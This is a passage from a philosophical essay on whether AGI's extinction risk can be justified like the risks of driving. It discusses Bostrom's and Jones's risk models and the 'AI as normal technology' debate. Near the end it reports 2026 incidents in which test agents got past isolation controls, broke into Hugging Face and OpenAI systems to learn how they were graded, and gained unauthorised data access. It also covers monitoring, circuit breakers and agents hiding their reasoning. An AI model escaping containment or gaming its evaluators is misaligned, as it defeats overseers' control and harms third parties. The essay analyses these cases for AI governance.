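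Fletcher saw no point in moving losses between people who endanger each other equally. Keating replies that injuries disrupt people's lives far more than risks do. Even when a risk is mutual, he thinks it is fairer to spread the cost of injuries across everyone who benefits from the activity than to leave it with a few unlucky victims. He also regards the risk of driving as only roughly mutual, because drivers differ in skill, vehicle and how urgently they need to travel. Liability insurance can spread the cost, since drivers who never hit anyone help to compensate people hit by others.

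Insurance works best for many similar accidents that don't all happen at once. A company that fills enough glass bottles knows that some will burst, and it can include the cost of the injuries in the price of a drink. Extinction would happen at most once, and it would kill the insurers and customers along with everyone else, so no premium could cover it. Keating holds that a business may reasonably impose the risks that remain after due care, but acts unreasonably if it then refuses to pay for the harm. An AI company can pay for the harm caused by a faulty medical chatbot, but not for human extinction.

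Money is a poor remedy even for one death. In his later *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, Keating argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe, irreparable injuries than against injuries that money can fully repair. His *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* points to American rules on environmental and workplace hazards, which require more precaution than a comparison of costs would justify.

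No company could come close to affording to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites a typical American value of about $10 million per life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that rate, compensation for a 0.15 percent risk of death would be $15,000 per person, or $123 trillion for 8.2 billion people. That is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. People in poorer countries would probably accept less, but the total would still be far too large. For the people at risk to benefit overall, the gains would have to come from AGI itself.

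### The case that everyone would gain

A factory's neighbours may have no use for its product, but almost everyone could use a cure for cancer, dementia or ageing. Everybody ages, so the eight billion people who bear the risk of AGI are the same people who stand to benefit from such cures. The overlap is closer than in driving, where pedestrians bear some of the risk from motorists' trips.

Medical knowledge also spreads well. Finding a drug is expensive, but making another dose is often cheap. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but vaccination eventually eradicated it, which protected even people who never had the vaccine. If AGI eradicated other diseases, the poor and the sick would have the most to gain. A defender of building AGI could say this is the opposite of the divided society Hansson feared.

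### Surgery for eight billion patients

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this case in detail. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for other work.

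His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

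(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's second model, each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction, but some people die before the launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

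(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table gives some results of the formula.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work is slow, waiting does little to reduce the danger, so launching is the better choice in the model even at risks that most people would find appalling. A short wait removes most of the danger if the work is fast.

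Bostrom tests these results by changing his assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3 percent a year, the threshold in his simplest model falls from 97 to 44 percent. He also accounts for most people's reluctance to bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Both changes generally favour longer waits, while a better quality of life after the launch favours shorter ones.

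In his most detailed models, safety work speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. The best plan in these models is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

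Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.76 percent of the population because most people alive today are still far from old age. If the formula uses the actual rate and safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6 percent rather than 19 percent. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, but less than a third as many would die during a short delay as Bostrom's figure suggests.

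The model also counts only expected years of life. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of the population that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. A launch certain to kill 90 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his simplest test. The launch would harm the 90 percent, even though it might have improved each person's prospects beforehand. Ex ante and ex post contractualists already dispute, on a much smaller scale, whether better prospects can justify such harm.

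In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper deliberately isolates one part of a more complicated ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of moving fast and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

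### How much is greater wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends mainly on longer lives, but AGI could also make people much richer. Jones calculates how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for each benefit. He measures a person's wellbeing in a year by

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is what she consumes, ū is a constant, and γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is exactly 1, Jones replaces the last term with the logarithm of consumption, and wellbeing has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū, however rich she becomes.

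In Jones's first model, AI increases consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Jones chose a very high growth rate that some observers think AI could achieve, and he says he made up the extinction risk for illustration. With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and create a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, they should not start.

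His second model treats extinction as a single risk taken when people adopt the technology. The case with γ at 2 shows how it works. Set an average American's current consumption at 1. Jones estimates that a year of her life is worth about six times what she consumes in it, which makes ū equal to 7 and gives

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Her wellbeing is now 6, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after an adjustment for births, and assumes a 1 percent yearly death rate, so the two together reduce the weight of future wellbeing by 2 percent a year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Total welfare is then

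7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the total becomes

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Now suppose that AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. Welfare becomes

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458.0,

and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. The table gives his results for other values of γ, including an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

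| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because AI would then reduce one risk of death while adding another.

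The calculation also shows why the rich and the poor might disagree. With γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, someone consuming a quarter of the American average should accept a 21 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, while someone consuming twice the average should accept only 2.4 percent. But the calculation assumes consumption grows equally fast for everyone. If the poorer person's consumption keeps growing by 2 percent and her life gets no longer, she gains nothing and should accept no risk.

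### Do the benefits need AGI?

Only gains that people could not get more safely by other means count in AGI's favour. Decker says that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent death, but he doesn't explain why more specialised systems could not do it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already helped biologists without matching people at most cognitive work. A system that designs drugs or reads scans does not need to match them either.

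Bostrom accepts that narrower AI, or medical research without AI, might produce treatments for ageing, and that this could make it best to launch AGI considerably later. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because most people now alive could still expect to live long enough to benefit.

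Even a partial medical advance without AGI would lower the risk worth accepting to build it. In Bostrom's more modest case, AGI would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, which would justify a risk of up to 33 percent. If narrower systems could raise it to 50 years, AGI would add only ten more, and the threshold would fall to 17 percent.

A defender of building AGI can reply that nobody has cured ageing with specialised tools, and that the problem may need a system that reasons across all of biology. Narrow systems could also be dangerous, since one that designs medicines might help somebody design a pathogen. These are fair points, but they make the benefit of AGI a scientific guess, whereas people already know that shops need roads to get food.

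### Delaying a benefit and losing it

If developers wait ten years to build AGI, most people now alive will still be there to enjoy whatever it brings, but those who die in the meantime will miss it. A one-year delay would deprive at most 62 million people, or 0.76 percent of the population, of that chance. This is an upper limit because AGI would not save everyone as soon as it launched. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

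Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Yet his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but making and delivering the treatments would still take time. The very old and gravely ill, who are supposed to gain most from an early launch, are also the least likely to live until the treatments arrive.

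How long a person should want to wait depends heavily on age. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a 48 percent risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. The formula understates the gap, because a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. Her chance of dying during a ten-year wait is only about 0.7 percent, so in terms of survival alone, waiting is worthwhile for her if it makes extinction even one percentage point less likely.

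The surgery comparison is weakest for her. She is more like a healthy visitor whom the surgeon wants to operate on today because the patients can't wait. She may still be better off than if AGI were never built, but a later, safer launch would be better for her. Cai argues that people can reject a risk when a lower one would bring a similar benefit, which fits her case well. The dying patient has an equally personal complaint against waiting, since a later launch will bring him nothing.

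Bostrom thinks that if policy favours the worst off, the patient's interests should get extra weight, which would make the best timeline even shorter. But Hansson's condition also requires that each person gains, and adding up weighted interests does not ensure that.

Delay can also lead to permanent loss. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become a lasting ban, or that development might move to less scrupulous countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, so that AI then advanced too suddenly for people to adapt. These risks are reasons to design a pause with a clear purpose and a way to end it, but they don't show that every delay means giving up AGI.

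Jones, too, says it may be best to wait while people can still lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error had stopped his program from finding the best decisions in some cases, and that the corrected version does favour pausing in some of them.

### Who secures a share for everyone else?

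New medicines can take years to reach the people who need them most. In 1996, combination drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable illness for patients in rich countries. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. But at the end of 2003, only a few percent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were getting them. Millions eventually got them, after years of work by campaigners, governments and donors.

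A defender can take some comfort from the ending, because the knowledge spread and the price fell. But people could fight for access because they still had votes, labour and allies that governments and companies cared about. If AGI did most of the work, people outside the companies and their customers might have less to bargain with. Company pledges to share profits would help only if outsiders could enforce them. Bostrom sets aside the question of who profits in his paper, although he acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others.

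The benefits of roads are harder to withhold than those of AGI would be. A carmaker cannot stop an ambulance from reaching a pedestrian, but an AI company could choose its customers, set the price of a treatment or keep its best systems for itself. A government could also deny the technology to rival countries.

### Could AGI pay for itself by removing other risks?

One benefit of AGI might be greater safety. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, including those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could leave people exposed to them for longer. Suppose that the other existential risks add up to 0.1 percent a year and that AGI would remove them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, and it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AGI by more than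 that.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the same two dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A developer's willingness to gamble with her own life is therefore weak evidence that the gamble is good for everyone else.

If AI removed other risks, people who never buy an AI product would benefit too, which would help a defender meet Hansson's condition. For example, if AI eliminated all road deaths, the average person's risk of dying over ten years would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. That would make up for an extinction risk of the same size over the same period, but not for a much larger one. People may not need AGI to get this benefit. Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities can do little besides drive, yet they have fewer injury crashes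 per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own research.

### Certain benefits and possible ones

Suppose everyone who survived AGI were sure to get the benefits Jones describes, 10 percent growth and half the death rate. On his figures with γ at 2, an average American would gain from any launch with a risk below 29 percent. A defender of the launch could then argue more strongly than a coal plant owner that the project meets Hansson's condition, at least when the alternative is never building AGI. The healthy 20-year-old could still ask for a later launch, even though the project would offer her some benefit.

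If she has only a 50 percent chance of receiving those benefits when AGI succeeds, and otherwise lives as she would have without AGI, the highest risk worth taking falls from 29 to 17 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, it falls to 3.9 percent. Both figures are still far above the risk of driving, so uncertainty about whether she will benefit does not by itself refute the defender's argument.

Bostrom's larger benefit is even harder to discount enough to rule out the risk. In his simplest model, a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years adds so much to a person's life expectancy that she should accept a 25 percent chance of extinction for it. She may reasonably doubt a method that justifies so large a risk for a benefit she will almost certainly never receive.

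An expected gain for everyone also doesn't make the division of benefits fair. If a billionaire had a 90 percent chance of getting treatment and a farmer in Malawi had a 1 percent chance, both might expect to gain, but the farmer would bear the same danger for a much smaller chance of treatment. Governments could improve her position before a launch, for instance with treaties that guarantee access to new medicines or with public ownership of part of the companies. She could then weigh that guarantee against the risk while she could still object to it.

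## Does treating AI as a normal technology make the comparison hold?

Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent assumes that an AI system could escape human control and harm everyone at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity and the internet. If they are right, AI would spread slowly, fail in small ways, stay under human control, and endanger people roughly as cars and power plants do.

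Narayanan and Kapoor think machines could eventually do most cognitive tasks, just as machines now do most physical work, but they expect the change to take decades. They don't use "normal" to mean that AI is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. "Normal technology" is also partly a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can and should control.

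### Slow spread and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but organisations change much more slowly. Electric generators barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them.

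Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only in stages, as safety allowed. On this view, people learn to make AI safe by using it, as they did with cars.

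Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about control on the difference between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think organisations can limit a system's power by giving it access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

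"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies usually have good reason to prevent accidents. It gives the example of four companies developing driverless cars. Waymo, the most cautious, did best commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is harder to trace to a product, as it is with social media, so regulators would have to step in there.

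For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power and reject the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not to build reactors. A careless reactor operator mainly endangers people nearby, and in many countries those people turned against the technology. A government that let companies deploy unsafe AI would likewise mostly hurt its own population, so it has a reason to regulate them. This argument has limits even for reactors, since Chernobyl exposed people across Europe to radiation. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

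### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero, and further observation or research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was already on course to hit. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, because a 10 percent estimate of its chance within a decade mostly reflects that nobody can know how events will unfold.

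Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same category as the asteroid because the feared scenarios rest on assumptions that may be false. In the best-known scenario, an AI system takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They reply that no organisation would give a system so much power before it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to quickly fetch paperclips ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A more sophisticated system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

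The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, rejects this use of "speculative". Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war, like that of AI catastrophe, at 0 or 100 percent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. The group accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

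It also argues that people should not neglect a risk because it is speculative. At the start of March 2020, some people were very uncertain about the danger of a COVID pandemic but still acted as if they knew they were safe. They dismissed the danger because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China.

Even if the distinction is sound, calling the risk of AGI speculative does little to defend building it. The asteroid's 2 percent chance of impact was speculative, and astronomers were still right to keep tracking it. Nobody put the asteroid there, but developers choose to build AGI, so the people they endanger can reasonably ask them to find out whether the risk is zero before they continue. Research may not be enough to find out, because some facts about advanced AI may come to light only after somebody builds it, whereas astronomers could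 track the asteroid without making it more dangerous.

### The four features if AI is normal

If AI is a normal technology, its risks would be more mutual. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. A hospital with diagnostic software and a haulage company with driverless lorries would each endanger outsiders and face some danger from other organisations' systems. As AI spread, more of the people at risk would also impose it, as happened when car ownership grew. People who never used AI would still face the risk without imposing it, as pedestrians do with cars.

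Each person's risk would also be small, because organisations would find most faults while a system was doing work where mistakes did little harm. Insurers and regulators could use records of frequent small accidents to estimate the risk. A regulator could then compare the risk from an AI system with the limits it sets for factories and reactors, which nobody can do with an estimate of extinction risk.

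On this view, countries can avoid the risk more easily than individuals can. A patient can't choose which software her hospital runs. But if accidents mostly harm people where the system operates, a country can protect its residents by not letting it operate, as Austria did with the reactor at Zwentendorf. A country couldn't, however, protect its residents from human extinction by banning the use of AI within its borders.

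If AI is a normal technology, its benefits would arrive alongside its risks, so people could keep checking whether they were better off. But the benefits would be smaller and slower than many defenders of AGI hope. Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk depends on superintelligence greatly extending people's lives soon after its launch. A defender cannot claim both that benefit and the low risk of a technology that takes decades to change the economy. The benefits also would not spread evenly by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring problems typical of capitalist societies, such as inequality, and want governments to share out its gains and compensate people who lose from automation.

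If AI failures stay local, they are also less correlated. One hospital's software can go wrong without affecting another's, so the total harm in a year would be fairly predictable, as it is on the roads. This holds only if the systems are separate. The philosopher Paul Virilio held that every invention brings its own kind of accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck, and that globally connected systems can fail everywhere at once, as kolaking recounts in *How a French philosopher’s warnings about speed and power*. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern, because a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also acknowledge that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could "take down civilization with it". They propose keeping AI decentralised, but the market may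 not do that.

### Different facts, the same moral test

This case for the comparison consists entirely of claims about how AI will behave and how people will use it. Someone who accepts Hansson's rule can apply it unchanged to normal and abnormal technologies, and may get opposite answers. Coal power was a normal technology when it was killing more than 43,000 older Americans a year, so calling a technology normal does not make its risks acceptable either.

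Narayanan and Kapoor rely on one moral principle about what governments may do. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this is why many people opposed California's AI safety bill, whose supporters assumed dangers that the opponents didn't believe in.

A critic can use the principle too, because reasonable people can also reject the controversial belief that AI will remain controllable. A developer who acts on that belief endangers everyone else if it is false. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection applies to companies as well as governments. A liberal might answer that the state must meet a higher standard because it can use force. That is a reason to be cautious about a ban, but it doesn't show that the developer is entitled to impose the risk.

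The view that AI is a normal technology is strongest on accidents that happen while people use AI. It is weaker on misuse and on the development of the most capable systems, because both can happen before hospitals and factories reorganise to use AI.

### Thompson's objection and resilience

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the view that AI is a normal technology. He lists disruptions that earlier technologies also caused, including financial bubbles, lost jobs and a dangerous period before regulation caught up, as in American coal mining. To him, the economic evidence seemed to fit this pattern. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was still rising among radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. But he also considers the possibility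 that AI will write better versions of itself, which would have no historical precedent. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. As they describe his argument, AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers do not expect, which justifies extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They answer that their argument from slow adoption was only ever about jobs. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection from misuse, since an attacker does not need an organisation to adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

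They call a government's action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to control more and more of what people may research and publish.

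"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover. Governments responded to early computer worms without restricting access to the internet. Developers improved browsers and operating systems, and companies paid people who reported security flaws. To guard against biological attacks, laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Some of these defences would also make it harder for a misaligned system to do serious damage.

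Resilience limits the harm from AI, as seat belts and ambulances limit the harm from driving. It makes the comparison more convincing where society has built it, but in many places society hasn't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call government efforts "underwhelming" and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. A defender of AGI can't justify today's risks by citing protections that nobody has funded yet.

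The reply presents it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves hospitals and taxpayers to pay for protection from a danger the companies help to create. Early motorists' organisations similarly made pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way. Keating would expect the companies to bear at least part of the cost. Resilience can lower the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe, but nobody can recover from extinction.

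### How fast is AI spreading?

In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that adoption was slower than it looked. AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users, rather than the most careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In 2025, an untested update to the chatbot Grok led it to call itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

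Software development has changed fastest. Newport, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 300 developers in the winter before the Hugging Face incident. Most said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Yet Narayanan says the number of employed software engineers is still growing, even though AI now writes most of the code. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explains that writing code is only about a third of the job. Engineers must also decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. As AI speeds up the coding, these other tasks take more of their time.

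Both sides can therefore be right about adoption, because people can take up a tool quickly long before it transforms the economy. The quick uptake matters more for the comparison with driving, because a doctor who consults a chatbot exposes her patient to its mistakes today, whether or not AI has raised productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expected cautious institutions to test systems before trusting them with serious decisions, but individual professionals have partly bypassed that check. Still, these mistakes harm one patient or client at a time, much as a careless driver does, so they don't show that AI could harm everyone at once.

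### Strong AGI would not be normal

Slow adoption elsewhere would not help if the danger arose inside an AI company. AI Futures Project expects these companies to use their newest models to speed up their own research, where regulation is light and the staff are already expert users. In its 2025 reply, it predicted that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and become far more capable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such progress to be gradual. AI Futures Project replies that its own forecast contains no sudden jumps either, and that progress without jumps can still be fast enough to be dangerous.

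The group agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a national intelligence agency. Besides using computer security, intelligence agencies try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The group thinks AI developers must similarly make sure that their systems don't want to harm people.

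People who reject the normal view don't always support restrictions. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* calls the idea of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway. It argues that slowing down is especially dangerous with an abnormal technology if adversaries keep going.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with three of the AI 2027 writers. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. All five think AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade. They disagree about whether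 that will happen. The three AI 2027 writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would slow its development.

This agreement greatly limits how a defender of AGI can use the normal view. The AGI in dispute is close to this strong AGI, though its definition is less demanding. A company that plans to build such a system within a few years can't cite Narayanan and Kapoor as evidence that the system will be as manageable as electricity, because by their own account the normal view is wrong if the company succeeds. If AGI instead takes many decades, the view may apply, but then it supports a slower project than the company's.

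The five also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They think rapid progress in secret is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

### The incidents of 2026

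In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. It had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part, apparently to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Dubach (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five customer datasets, a database and some internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that it had sent users altered software.

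The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blames the developers for weak controls. Later reports described other incidents at OpenAI, including one in which agents tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

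The damage was small, but it did not happen in the way the normal view had led people to expect. The agents were still in testing, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The risk was nonreciprocal, as with the reservoir in *Rylands*, because Hugging Face was not putting OpenAI in similar danger. These cases do not directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a country's AI accidents would mostly harm that country. But an agent with internet access can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, so there is less reason to expect harm from AI agents to stay local than harm from a reactor.

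Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and call for investment in better ways to control those agents.

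They still think that the incidents support much of their view. The agents' behaviour became public when the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm, and people reacted fiercely even to limited damage. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The companies also responded, and Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. People made cars and boilers safer in the same way.

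Many AI safety researchers, however, expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, making later incidents more common and more damaging. Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen told Cybernews for *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparisons with earlier technologies give people a false sense of security. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, rates the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control risk scale from 0 to 4. The institute's earlier *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves Level 1 for warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use.

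The incidents are good evidence that people can still catch and contain today's agents. They are weaker evidence about future agents, because today's were caught partly through their own incompetence, and more capable ones could have gone unnoticed for longer. Hugging Face announced that it had found an intruder in its systems, and Anthropic looked for problems only after its competitor's trouble became public, so the discoveries didn't depend on good monitoring by developers.

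They also weaken the distinction between speculative risks and others, and remove two of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restrictions, at least for dangerous testing. It is no longer speculative that agents can act against their developers' intentions and reach other organisations, though it remains uncertain whether such behaviour could ever become catastrophic. A government that limited dangerous tests would be responding to harm that had already occurred, and it would be restricting the companies responsible for that harm rather than companies whose customers misuse their products.

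### If you cannot decide between the views

Even a small chance that the pessimists are right can make building AGI as risky as driving. The same calculation works for the chance that AI is not a normal technology. The table is based on an assumed extinction risk of zero if AI is a normal technology, and of 10 or 1 percent over ten years if it is not.

| Confidence that AI is normal | Overall risk if the abnormal case carries a 10% risk | Multiple of road risk | Overall risk if it carries a 1% risk | Multiple of road risk |
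|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 33 | 0.5% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 2% | 13 | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 3.3 | 0.05% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.01% | 0.07 |

Someone who gives the normal view an 80 percent chance of being right would still expect more danger from AI than from traffic in either case. At 95 percent, whether she expects more danger from AI depends on how dangerous she thinks abnormal AI would be.

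The other features, such as whether the risk is mutual or avoidable, can't be averaged in the same way. If she is 80 percent confident in the normal view, she faces an 80 percent chance of risks much like those of driving and a 20 percent chance of a danger that a few people impose on everyone and that no one can escape or recover from. If the second possibility turns out to be true, the fact that the first was likelier does not compensate her.

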